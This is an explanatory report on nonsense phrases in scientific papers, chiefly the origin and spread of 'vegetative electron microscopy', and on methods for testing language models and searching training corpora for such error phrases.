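- **Copying.** An author who pastes a paragraph from a 2020 paper into a 2025 paper may copy "arbitrary timberland" with it. The phrase then dates from 2020 or earlier, and the author of the 2025 paper may never have used a spinner.
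- **Reuse.** If an author picked up a phrase by reading earlier papers, its first appearance may help to date the tool, but later appearances don't.
- **False dates.** The stated date may be wrong, as it probably is for some of the Academ-AI examples dated before 2022.
- **Silent changes.** After a stealth correction, today's text may differ from the text that appeared on the publication date.

An archived copy or a PubPeer comment quoting the phrase is firmer evidence because it shows that the phrase was in the paper by a certain date, though not how much earlier someone wrote it.

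A sudden rise in the use of a phrase can also be a clue, as in the recent puzzle of Latin species names appearing in papers that have nothing to do with biology. Scielo México's *¿Un pez en artículos médicos?* (2026) reprints a post about it by the writer Jack Ryan. "Parazacco spilurus subsp. spilurus", a freshwater fish, appears in at least 20 papers, including one on knee and ankle injuries in firefighters. In one place, that paper also has "homo sapiens protective equipment" instead of "personal protective equipment".

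Nearly all the papers came out after August 2025, although the authors had submitted some of them around May. Ryan wonders whether an update to a language model or translation program caused the errors. If the names were already in the manuscripts submitted in May, any such update must have come before then. If authors added the names while revising, it could have come later.

The same fish names also appear in an online novel and in product listings on Alibaba, so the tool is probably available to the public. Every author on the papers with these names was at a Chinese institution. In a later comment on the newsletter No Breakthroughs, Ryan reports that individual Chinese characters correspond to particular species names, which makes a translation error more likely. But the authors gave explanations ranging from plugins to the Chinese language model DeepSeek, and translation did not seem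 to account for every paper. Ryan had still not identified the tool, even though a fish name in a table of firefighters' injuries is an obvious error.

### If language models learn the phrases

Attribution could become harder. Cabanac told Retraction Watch that, to his knowledge, language models do not produce tortured phrases. But he warned that they may start to as more papers containing such phrases are published and people come to accept them, a process he calls "normalization of deviance". Language models learn from published text, including unretracted papers that contain these phrases.

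No published test seems to have measured how often current models write spinner phrases without being asked to. The closest evidence concerns "vegetative electron microscopy", which came from scanning and translation errors rather than a spinner. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*) gave several models passages from the papers where the phrase originated and let them continue the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

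So a model can learn an error phrase from its training data. The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 also suggests that error phrases could help to date the model behind a text. But Snoswell and colleagues prompted the models with passages that lead up to the phrase, which is much more likely to produce it than asking for a new paragraph about microscopes. A model is also more likely to write "random forest" than "arbitrary timberland", because its training data must contain the correct term far more often.

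*How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tests whether language models detect when a paper misrepresents a source. One of its cases bears on Cabanac's worry about acceptance. A model was given a passage with "device learning" in place of "machine learning". It detected the difference but labelled it "a minor typo" and classified the citation as correct. This is one example, and it concerns reading rather than writing. Still, a model that checks manuscripts this way would let tortured phrases through, and later models could then learn from them.

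Even a small change in how often language models write a phrase could affect how reliably it identifies a spinner, because so many authors use the models. Suppose 100 authors use a language model for each one who uses a spinner. If the spinner writes "arbitrary timberland" in 20% of its texts and the model does so in one in 100,000, practically all the papers with the phrase come from the spinner. If the model's rate rises to one in 1,000, a third of them come from the model, even though the phrase is still 200 times as likely to appear in a text from the spinner.

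## How "vegetative electron microscopy" reached papers and language models

Researchers have traced "vegetative electron microscopy" further than any other error phrase, from printed pages of the 1950s to published papers and the output of language models. There is good evidence that some models learned the phrase, but much less that a model put it into any particular paper, although news reports often presented it as model-generated.

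The real technique is scanning electron microscopy, which scans a narrow beam of electrons across a sample line by line to build an image of its surface. In biology, "vegetative" can describe plant growth or bacterial cells that are growing rather than dormant as spores, but it does not describe any way of using an electron microscope.

### From a two-column page to a correction

Snoswell and colleagues trace "vegetative electron microscopy" to scans of two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*, which was printed in two columns. In a 1959 article from the journal on bacterial cell walls, the left column mentions "the vegetative cell wall" and the right column mentions a study done "by means of electron microscopy". "Vegetative" is directly opposite "electron microscopy", so software that ignores the gap between the columns reads them as one phrase.

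The phrase next appeared in the English abstracts and captions of two Iranian papers, published in 2017 and 2019. Nobody seems to have remarked on it until 2022. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes how a Russian chemist noticed it in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater, published that year in Springer Nature's *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. The chemist commented on PubPeer in November and told Magazinov, who used Google Scholar to find several more papers containing the phrase, most with authors from Iran. Magazinov also suggested the 1959 article as the source.

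Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024. The notice lists "nonstandard phrases" among several concerns about a group of articles, along with compromised peer review and irrelevant references. Nicholas Wise, an investigator at the University of Cambridge, had also matched the paper to a Persian-language advertisement on Telegram for authorship. A reader had found the paper because of the phrase, but it had more serious problems, and the publisher might not have retracted it for the phrase alone.

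MDPI corrected another paper instead of retracting it. It replaced "vegetative" with "scanning", removed some irrelevant citations and changed "extracellular cells" to "extracellular membrane". Merged columns in an old bacteriology journal would not explain "extracellular cells", so something else had gone wrong with the paper's wording, perhaps in translation or rewriting.

Elsevier at first defended the phrase, which had appeared in a February 2024 paper in *Industrial Crops and Products*. The paper's senior author was also an editor at the journal. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". This is hard to believe because the paper used the supposed technique on cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup, and Magazinov mocked the idea that this was a vegetative structure.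 Researchers also don't usually name a type of electron microscopy after the sample. Elsevier had issued a correction by mid-April 2025, about two months after defending the wording.

Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers with the phrase in Google Scholar that April. Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* wrote of "dozens", which slightly overstates the count. Later counts are harder to interpret because Google Scholar also indexes papers that discuss the case, and the publicity has encouraged more of them.

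A larger figure, 78 papers, also circulates. It comes from a list Cabanac posted of every paper in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* that the Problematic Paper Screener had flagged for any reason, including the retracted one. These papers cannot all contain "vegetative electron microscopy", since Google Scholar found only 22 papers with the phrase across all journals.

### Merged columns or a missing dot

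Readers of the Retraction Watch article soon pointed to a second explanation, which had come up on Reddit. In Persian, "scanning" is *robeshi* (روبشی) and "vegetative" is *royashi* (رویشی). The words differ by one letter, and in the middle of a word the only difference between the two letters is whether they have one dot or two underneath. The letters are also next to each other on a standard Persian keyboard.

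Snoswell and colleagues call this a translation error, but the translation may have been correct. If an author typed *royashi* by mistake, a program that rendered it as "vegetative" translated it correctly. A human translator could also have misread a correct *robeshi*, especially in small print or a poor scan.

The two explanations cover different texts:

| Text with the phrase | Merged columns | Persian dot |
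|---|---|---|
| Scans of the 1950s articles | Explain it | Cannot explain it |
| Iranian papers of 2017 and 2019 | Only if someone copied the phrase from a scan | Explains them directly |
| Later papers by Iranian authors | Through copying or a language model | Explains them directly |
| Papers by authors who know no Persian | Through copying or a language model | Only through copying, a translator or a language model |

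For the Iranian papers, the dot is the better explanation because it accounts for the authors' nationality, the dates, and the phrase appearing where "scanning electron microscopy" should be. If authors everywhere had picked up the phrase from the same models, Iranians should have written only a small share of the papers. Their large share could also come from a single group whose members copied from one another, as Magazinov suspected, but that wouldn't explain where the group first got the phrase.

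Finding a page where merged columns form the phrase is weaker evidence of its origin than it looks, because the search began with the phrase. Old journals contain so many adjacent lines that some could form it by chance. Suppose there are 100,000 scanned two-column pages on bacteria and microscopy, with 50 lines each, or 5 million pairs of lines. If "vegetative" ends one left-hand line in 1,000, and "electron microscopy" begins one right-hand line in 2,500, the phrase should appear by chance about twice. With these invented figures, an investigator would probably find a page with the phrase even if no author had taken it from there.

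The Persian text of the 2017 and 2019 papers could show where the error arose. If it uses *royashi* ("vegetative"), the mistake predates the translation. If it uses *robeshi* ("scanning"), someone made the mistake while translating into English or took the English phrase from elsewhere. Investigators could also search Persian papers for the Persian equivalent of "vegetative electron microscopy". Finding it in papers from before 2017 would strongly support the explanation that the two Persian words were confused because they differ by a dot, since an author writing in Persian is unlikely to have got the phrase from a badly scanned English page.

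The abbreviation is another clue. An author who means scanning electron microscopy but gets one word wrong may still abbreviate it as "SEM", as in the tortured abbreviations that Clausse and colleagues collected. An author or a program that has learned the nonsense phrase as a term would be more likely to write "VEM".

Some errors may not come from the authors. One reader commenting on Retraction Watch pointed to a 2020 abstract from an Iranian journal that contained the phrase. Another reader found it in the web version of the abstract but not in the PDF. If that is right, someone preparing the web page may have introduced it.

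The same comment thread has a similar case from Chinese. Political writing in China often uses a slogan that means roughly "to cultivate morality and educate people", and machine translation sometimes turns it into "Khalid ents". The program apparently treats the first two characters as a name and the last two as "tree people". Such a phrase can spread through many papers without any language model having learned it, because the authors all start from the same slogan.

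### The test at Queensland University of Technology

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, of Queensland University of Technology, tested whether and when language models had learned the phrase by having older and newer models continue excerpts from the two 1950s articles. They then compared what was known about the training data of the models that produced the phrase and those that did not.

A language model continues a text by giving every possible next word a probability. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each calculated with the earlier words in place:

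P(phrase) = P("vegetative") × P("electron" after "vegetative") × P("microscopy" after "vegetative electron")

The middle factor, the probability of "electron" after "vegetative", is the most informative. "Vegetative" is a normal word in an article about bacteria, but a word like "cell" should follow it. A model that gives "electron" a high probability there was probably trained on the merged text or something very like it.

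The next table adds each model's size and, where the developers have published them, the main sources of its training data. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Main training data | Wrote the phrase |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | up to 340 million | Wikipedia, books | No |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | up to 1.5 billion | Web pages linked from Reddit | No |
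| GPT-3 | 2020 | up to 175 billion | Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit, books, Wikipedia | Yes, consistently |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 (version shown) | Not published | Not published in detail | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Not published | Not published in detail | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | Not published | Not published in detail | Yes |

Snoswell and colleagues give a figure only for GPT-3.5. Its 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase, and these were 2.2 times as likely as the next candidate. The ratio shows that the phrase was the more likely completion but not how likely it was, since probabilities of 22% and 10% give the same ratio as 2.2% and 1%. They also do not report the number of excerpts, the number of attempts per model or the sensible alternatives that the older models chose.

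### How the trail led to Common Crawl

GPT-3 wrote the phrase and GPT-2 did not, so the researchers inferred that GPT-3 had probably learned it from data that GPT-2 was not trained on. The biggest addition was Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that the team could make this comparison only because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 names Common Crawl as a source. Many companies train on Common Crawl, which could explain why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also wrote the phrase.

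This makes Common Crawl the most likely source, and Snoswell and colleagues claim no more than that. But GPT-3's training data also added a larger set of pages linked from Reddit and two collections of books whose contents OpenAI did not describe. BERT's training on Wikipedia and books does not rule out those collections, because the books were different.

It is also unclear how the merged text got from the scans into Common Crawl, which consists mostly of web pages. Publishers and libraries usually put old articles online as page images or PDFs, so for the text to reach the training data this way, some web page must have displayed or quoted it. Snoswell and colleagues do not name such a page. Finding one in Common Crawl, dated before GPT-3's training, would be much better evidence than a process of elimination.

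GPT-3 could also have learned the phrase from the abstracts of the Iranian papers of 2017 and 2019, which are old enough and which journals put on ordinary web pages. The test used excerpts from the 1950s articles, and a model that completes those with the phrase has probably seen the scanned text, but the test cannot show whether the scans or the abstracts mattered more.

### What the test leaves open

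GPT-3 is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models generally memorise more of their training data. The phrase may have appeared a few times in GPT-2's training data without the model memorising it. If so, size would explain the difference between the two models, and the argument for Common Crawl would lose its main support.

BERT is an even less suitable comparison because, like SciBERT, it fills in hidden words and was not designed to continue a text. A fair test would be to hide "electron" in the merged sentence and check how BERT fills the gap. Snoswell and colleagues do not explain how they adapted their test for BERT.

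The excerpts cause another problem, because a model can recite a badly scanned page without treating "vegetative electron microscopy" as the name of a technique. For example, given the words "'Twas brillig, and the slithy", a large language model will probably continue with "toves" because it has memorised Lewis Carroll's poem, but it will not use the word in a report on lizards.

The small number of published papers containing the phrase suggests that language models rarely used it in ordinary writing. Suppose that authors had used models to write the methods sections of 50,000 papers involving electron microscopy by April 2025. If the models had written the phrase in one of every 100 sections, about 500 papers would have contained it before proofreading. Google Scholar found 22, including some from before GPT-3. Even if authors caught nine errors out of ten, the models could not have made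 the mistake much more often than once in 100 sections. The figure of 50,000 is a guess, but scanning electron microscopy is a very common technique.

A model's ability to write the phrase also does not show that it wrote a given paper. The 2017 and 2019 papers predate GPT-3, and the models that existed in 2019 failed the test. The wastewater paper drew its PubPeer comment in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was written too early for ChatGPT, though GPT-3 was available. A chatbot could have introduced the phrase into later papers, but so could the Persian dot or copying from an earlier paper, both of which are documented sources of the phrase.

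Snoswell and colleagues began looking at language models because the phrase became more common in the 2020s. Language models could explain that rise, but so could the network of authors whom Magazinov suspected of plagiarising one another, since each copied passage would add another paper containing the phrase. Magazinov combined the two explanations, suggesting that a model might have generated the phrase once or a few times and the network might then have copied the text. The university's test supports the claim that a model could have generated the phrase, but not that one did or that the network copied it.

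Some accounts of the test went further. Freethink wrote that the researchers had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory, and Gizmodo wrote that AI had replicated the error across the web. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044*, an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout. But it dates the incident to 15 April 2025, the day Snoswell and colleagues published their article, which is at least seven years too late for anyone using the catalogue to study when such errors happen. It also lists Common Crawl among the AI systems involved.

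### A stronger test

Researchers could separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training data by testing models that differ in only one of them. Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, is suitable because its standard versions range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters but were all trained on the same text in the same order. Researchers would first need to search that text to confirm that it contains the phrase. If only the larger versions then completed the excerpts with the phrase, GPT-2's failure to do so would be weak evidence about its training data. If even the smallest versions did, GPT-2's training data probably didn't contain the phrase.

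The opposite comparison needs two models of the same size, one trained with the suspect pages and one without. Nobody could afford to train such a pair at the size of GPT-3, but it is feasible with small models.

Better prompts would help to distinguish memory of one page from general use of the phrase:

| Prompt | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A 1950s excerpt, ending just before the phrase | Whether the model remembers this passage |
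| Other lines from the same page, joined across the columns | Whether it has memorised the whole bad scan |
| A sentence from the 2017 or 2019 paper, ending just before the phrase | Whether it learned from the Iranian papers |
| A request for a methods section on imaging a surface | Whether it uses the phrase in ordinary writing |
| A Persian sentence with *robeshi*, for translation into English | Whether it confuses the two words |

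The second prompt is particularly useful because a badly scanned page has dozens of nonsensical phrases made by joining unrelated words, and only "vegetative electron microscopy" became famous. A model that also reproduces the others has memorized the page, but if it writes only the famous one, that phrase more likely appeared in several places in its training data.

The test also needs a comparison phrase that is equally absurd but absent from the training data, perhaps "dormant electron microscopy". After an excerpt about spores and microscopes, a model might give such a phrase some probability because the words fit the subject. Only the extra probability it gives the real error phrase, compared with this one, would be evidence that it had learned the error.

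Researchers would have to ask for a methods section thousands of times, since the phrase is likely to be rare. They would also need to publish the prompts, the exact model versions and the settings that control how much the output varies, because nobody can repeat the test once companies withdraw the old models.

None of this would identify the author of a particular paper. An investigator would need drafts, a saved chatbot conversation or a credible account from the authors. The Persian original would also help, because if it contains the wrong word, the English phrase can be explained without a language model.

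GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were current when Snoswell and colleagues tested them, but several generations of models have followed. The results are now mainly evidence about how models picked up an error between 2020 and 2024. Results from a 2026 model would not be directly comparable, because its training data probably also includes the news coverage. The model could complete the 1950s excerpt with the phrase because journalists had reprinted both, or avoid the phrase in a methods section because hundreds of web pages call it nonsense. Researchers would have to record whether a model wrote the phrase as a real technique or as a well-known mistake.

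### Digital fossils

Snoswell and colleagues call "vegetative electron microscopy" a digital fossil and consider such errors nearly impossible to remove. The idea is useful because it separates an error's origin from its survival. People and programs can copy the text without any information about how the mistake arose.

Unlike a fossil, the error can multiply, because a language model can write it into new documents that may later become training data for other models. François Chollet, an AI researcher who was not involved in the work, told Freethink that he expects more of these problems as datasets include more machine-generated text.

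It is doubtful that the phrase is now "permanently embedded", as Snoswell and colleagues suggest it may be. It survived in several generations of models, but developers choose the training data for each new model, so a later one need not inherit it. The phrase's presence online is close to permanent, and even a correction can add to it, since a notice that "vegetative" should read "scanning" creates another page containing both words.

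Freethink also mentions Google's AI advising people to put glue on pizza, which the news site 404 Media traced to a post on Reddit. That error was different because the training data accurately recorded what a person had written, and the system presented a joke as real advice. With "vegetative electron microscopy", the data itself was wrong, and the model learned from a sentence nobody had written.

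The phrase did little harm because any specialist can see that it is nonsense. A merged line that produced a plausible term or a wrong dose would be much harder to notice. Shing-hon Lau, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a model that learns code with a security hole. If nobody notices, the model can repeat the hole in every program it helps to write.

The university's method cannot find such errors, because researchers have to know the phrase before they can test for it. A program could instead deliberately read thousands of old two-column pages straight across both columns, collect the resulting phrases and check which ones language models complete. Clausse and colleagues worked in a similar way with SpinBot. Models would have learned only a few of the phrases, but those would show whether "vegetative electron microscopy" is a rare accident or just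 the one somebody noticed.

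## How to search a training corpus for error phrases, and what removal costs

A model that completes a sentence with "vegetative electron microscopy" was probably trained on text containing the phrase, but the completion does not show which documents it came from. If the training corpus is public, anyone can search it to find how often the phrase occurs and in which documents. Scanning several trillion words for every query would be too slow, so search tools sort the text once and use the sorted version for each query.

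### A suffix array in miniature

Suppose the whole corpus is the eight words "we mine huge information since huge information grows". An auditor wants to count how often it contains "huge information", a tortured version of "big data".

A suffix is the text from one word to the end of the corpus. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order:

| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
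|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 8 | grows |
| 2 | 6 | huge information grows |
| 3 | 3 | huge information since huge information grows |
| 4 | 7 | information grows |
| 5 | 4 | information since huge information grows |
| 6 | 2 | mine huge information since huge information grows |
| 7 | 5 | since huge information grows |
| 8 | 1 | we mine huge information since huge information grows |

Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with "huge information" next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and the last. It starts in the middle, at rank 4, where the suffix begins with "information grows". That comes after "huge information" alphabetically, so the first match must be earlier in the list. Rank 2 matches and rank 1 doesn't, so the first match is at rank 2. A similar search finds the last match at rank 3. The count is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and the array gives the positions, 6 and 3.

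Each step of this binary search halves the part of the list left to search. In a corpus of 2.6 trillion words, the program needs about 42 steps to find each end of the run of matches. It never reads the matches in between, so counting a common phrase takes about as long as counting a rare one.

### The search tools and what they cover

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4), which together contain about 5 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. The index needs two bytes for each token and five for its place in the sorted order, or about 10 terabytes for the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. There is now also an index for the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute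 for AI, publishes the training data.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a compressed index that takes up 44% as much space as the text. It covers 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile and three Common Crawl snapshots from January to March 2025. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 terabytes, would take one large machine 1,200 days, or 1,500 machines 19 hours. Snoswell and colleagues wrote that most researchers outside big technology companies lack the computing resources to work at this scale. A lone researcher still lacks them, but a university consortium could probably afford them.

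*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes a search tool that works like a book's index, listing the documents that contain each word. It covers ten corpora, including the Pile, C4, RedPajama and peS2o, a collection of academic papers. The tool counts both documents and occurrences and can combine search terms, so an auditor could search a training corpus for fingerprints such as "bosom" AND "breast".

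OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lets the user start from a model's answer instead of a known phrase. It finds the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. At its release it covered three OLMo models. For the largest, it searched 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the output. If OLMo wrote "arbitrary timberland", OLMoTrace could show a paper containing the phrase, but the model might have learned it from another copy or put the words together itself.

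Exact matching also fails when somebody has changed the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens after the names in the code had changed. Every new name broke the match. A text spinner that changes one word in four does the same to prose, leaving runs of only three matching words. OLMoTrace can therefore find a tortured phrase but not the original text it was spun from.

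### Why outsiders cannot audit a closed corpus

All these tools need access to the training text, which the developers of most commercial models do not publish. An outsider can search Common Crawl, but developers who use it discard many of the pages and add other sources, such as books, licensed archives and text written by other models. A hit in Common Crawl therefore shows only that a model could have seen the phrase, and a search that finds nothing leaves the private sources unchecked.

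Snoswell and colleagues add that copyright takedowns have hampered attempts to reconstruct some of these datasets. Outsiders can still run completion tests, but the developer could do much better by searching the corpus and publishing the counts, without releasing any of the text.

### How to carry out an audit

The auditor should start with phrases with a demonstrated origin, such as strings from SCIgen's grammar or phrases that SpinBot has produced in a test. Ambiguous phrases such as "brain organization" are a poor choice.

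The list also needs a phrase that is certain to be in the corpus, because a broken index returns no hits, just as a search for an absent phrase does. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, began every batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, and rejected the batch if that phrase had no hits.

A search that omits any variant of a phrase will give too low a count. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted "as an AI language model" 742 times in Dolma, but 544 of these began with a capital A, so a case-sensitive search for the lower-case form would have missed 73% of them. For "I don't have feelings", one form of the apostrophe gave 4,114 hits and the other gave 3,197. Scanned pages add line breaks, double spaces and hyphenated words such as "micro-scopy".

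The next step is to remove duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama and more than 60% of those in the Pile were duplicates. The Pile's makers had deliberately included some sources several times. Elazar and colleagues' method only recognises identical documents, so two copies of an article with different page headers would count as two distinct documents. It is best to report both the number of distinct documents, which is a better guide to how many times people published the error, and the total number of copies, which is a better guide to how often a model was trained on it.

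Somebody then has to read the hits, or a random sample of them, and sort them into three groups. For "vegetative electron microscopy" these would be:

- use, as in a paper that claims to have examined its samples this way
- quotation, as in a news report about the phrase
- accident, as in a scan that joined two columns

A careful search still turns up many irrelevant pages. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched the web corpus FineWeb-2 for passages of EU law that contained errors the EU had since corrected. An AI model checked 209 of the candidate pages and found that 124 reproduced the error and 85 did not.

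Crawl dates help put the hits in order. FineWeb, a large English web corpus made from Common Crawl, stores each page's snapshot name and crawl date. The crawl date shows that the page existed by then, but the text may be much older. The result can also depend on which date the search counts from. Gracia looked for known errors in Internet standards on pages crawled more than a month after the error was reported, and found 60. Counting from the last update to the error's entry left only 2, mainly because a 2019 database migration had given many entries a new date. Auditors should therefore choose the dating rule before they see the results.

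The auditor then uses each hit's web address, citations and earlier copies to trace it to a paper or a scanned page. The oldest copy in the corpus may not be the source, because the crawler may have missed the original.

An audit of 10 million documents might produce these invented results:

| | Documents |
|---|---:|
| All hits | 90 |
| Distinct documents | 50 |
| Use | 20 |
| Quotation | 27 |
| Accident | 3 |

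If the corpus has 8 million distinct documents, the rate of use is 20 / 8 = 2.5 per million. Treating the hits as independent random events gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 3.9 per million. This range accounts only for chance, not for missed variants or sorting mistakes. The rate per billion tokens is also worth reporting, because documents vary widely in length. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in the Pile was an entire encyclopedia with 28 million tokens.

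### What a count of zero means

If a search of a sample finds nothing, the phrase may still be in the rest of the corpus. Suppose a share p of all documents contain it. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains none of them is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, it is −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

Gracia used a FineWeb sample of 147.6 million pages, about 1/150 of the whole corpus. If a phrase had no hits in that sample, its rate could be as high as 3 in 147.6 million, or one page in 49 million. The whole corpus could then contain up to about 450 pages with the phrase. If the search recognised only 60% of the spellings that occur, the limit would rise to 5 in 147.6 million, or about 750 pages in the whole corpus.

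The rule works only for random samples of pages. If the auditor searches a random selection of websites instead, and one website has all 450 copies, the search will probably miss them all.

If a search of the complete Pile with a working index returns no matches, the Pile does not contain that exact string, and no range is needed. In that case 3/n is useful only for conclusions about the wider body of text that the Pile's makers drew from.

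### Counts that researchers have published

Nobody seems to have published a count of tortured phrases, or of "vegetative electron microscopy", in Dolma, peS2o, FineWeb or Common Crawl. Some of these searches would take only minutes. The Pile would be a good place to start because it dates from 2020, so any hits for "vegetative electron microscopy" could not be news coverage of the phrase, whereas hits in Common Crawl's 2025 snapshots could be. If the Pile does contain the phrase, researchers could also run the model-size test on Pythia, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile.

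There are some figures for chatbot leftovers. Šekrst wanted to know where models get their statements about their own consciousness, and used infini-gram to count several typical phrases in the Pile and in Dolma. Two further datasets came from the later stage of training, in which developers turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant. These are the counts for "as an AI language model", including the capitalised form:

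| Dataset | Tokens | Occurrences | Per billion tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The Pile | 383 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Dolma v1.7 | 2.6 trillion | 742 | 0.28 |
| Example dialogues for training assistants | 0.65 billion | 1,737 | 2,664 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 0.53 billion | 2,591 | 4,907 |

By the 3/n rule, zero occurrences in 383 billion tokens is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.008 per billion tokens. The rate in Dolma is 36 times that limit, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. A much better explanation is that Dolma includes web pages from after ChatGPT's release.

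The 742 occurrences in Dolma are not a count of machine-written documents, because Šekrst did not remove duplicates or separate uses of the phrase from quotations of it, and journalists quote it often. The occurrences in the last two datasets are not contamination, because their makers included chatbot replies on purpose.

The example dialogues contain more than twice as many occurrences as Dolma in about 1/4,000 as much text, and this seems to affect what a model learns. Šekrst gave a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared six possible next words. "Feelings" got less than 2% of the probability throughout almost all of pretraining, over 4 trillion tokens, and 25% after the model had trained on the example dialogues. An auditor who wants to know why a model writes a chatbot phrase should therefore search the assistant-training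 data as well as the pretraining corpus.

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* tracks chatbot wording over time by measuring the combined frequency of seven expressions, including "delve", "rich tapestry", "certainly!" and "as a large language model", in each Common Crawl snapshot. The frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply, which fits the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier.

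However, most of the seven expressions are not error phrases. People wrote "delve" and "intertwined" long before ChatGPT, and some may now write them more often because they have read so much chatbot text. Hugging Face acknowledges that many pages with these expressions are not from ChatGPT, and that many ChatGPT pages contain none of them. The trend is good evidence that something changed in 2023, but it does not measure the share of machine-generated pages.

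### Strings that somebody planted

An accidental error phrase is awkward for testing whether a model trained on a text, because nobody chose the phrase or controlled how many copies there were. A canary string, which is a random sequence that somebody puts into a text to recognise it later, avoids this problem.

Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random sequences by the same method, prints one of them in a book and keeps the other 999 secret. A model that has never seen the book has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning the printed sequence the highest probability. If the printed sequence does rank first, the publisher has strong evidence that the model trained on the book or on a copy of that page. Nobody can run this test on "vegetative electron microscopy", because there is no set of 999 equivalent mistakes that somebody could have made but didn't.

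Makers of test questions for language models also use canaries, putting the same string in every file so that developers can find the files and leave them out of the training data. But if someone quotes the canary in a blog post, a model may learn it without seeing the test questions. Similarly, a document may contain an error phrase only because it quotes one.

A copyright trap is a made-up sentence that an author or publisher hides in a work to check later whether a model was trained on it. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 by putting traps into books and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They could not detect medium-length traps even after 100 repetitions. Longer traps, repeated 1,000 times, gave an AUC of 0.75. The AUC is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen sequence from the training data higher than one the model never saw, so 0.5 is no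 better than guessing. Software that removes repeated passages before training would remove most copies of such a trap.

### How many copies a model needs to see

Nik Khah studied ordinary sentences instead of planted ones. The sentences came from six well-known novels, and infini-gram supplied the number of copies in the training corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia. The test was whether OLMo 2, again in the version with about a billion parameters, found these sentences easier to predict than similar ones it had not seen, most of which differed by a single word:

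| Copies in the training corpus | AUC |
|---|---:|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, typically about 1,200 | 0.83 |

Sentences with more copies were not easier to recognise in the range from 1 to 999 copies, and the small decline is within the margin of error. The famous lines scored much higher, but there were only 12 of them, and the 95% range for their score runs from 0.65 to 0.98. People also quote famous lines in altered forms and discuss them at length, so the number of exact copies may not be the only reason they scored higher.

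In another comparison, Nik Khah avoided differences between sentences by giving the same 747 sentences to models from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families. Some sentences are more common in OLMo 2's corpus and others in Pythia's, so the test was whether each family did better than the other on the sentences more common in its own corpus. For models with about 7 billion parameters, the effect was very slight, with a correlation of −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation.

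This seems inconsistent with GPT-3's reliable completion of "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that a Google Scholar search found in only 22 papers. The difference may be due to GPT-3's size, which is more than 13 times that of the largest model in this comparison. Alternatively, the web may have had many more copies of the phrase than anyone has counted. A search of GPT-3's training data could test this second explanation if OpenAI allowed it.

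Nik Khah also found that changing one word and comparing the results can be misleading. The models preferred the novelist's wording in over 90% of cases, but for most models the preference was about as strong for sentences with one copy as for sentences with a hundred, because the author's word suited the sentence better. This should be less of a problem for error phrases, since "vegetative" suits "electron microscopy" so badly.

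### Deleting every document that contains the phrase

Developers should first consider how much harm the phrases do. Hugging Face trained two small models on text from each Common Crawl snapshot and found no sign that the recent snapshots, which contain a lot of chatbot wording, gave much worse results. It warns that this may not hold for much larger training runs. Average test scores would also not reveal whether a model treated one nonexistent microscope as real, so removing particular errors may still be worthwhile.

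The simplest way to remove an error phrase is to delete every document that contains it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete legitimate mentions, including their own article. In the invented audit above, a filter would remove 50 distinct documents, only 20 of which used the phrase as a real term. The other 30 would include the reports explaining that the phrase is nonsense. If the filter missed a few copies of the error because a line break split the phrase, the model would learn the error without the explanation.

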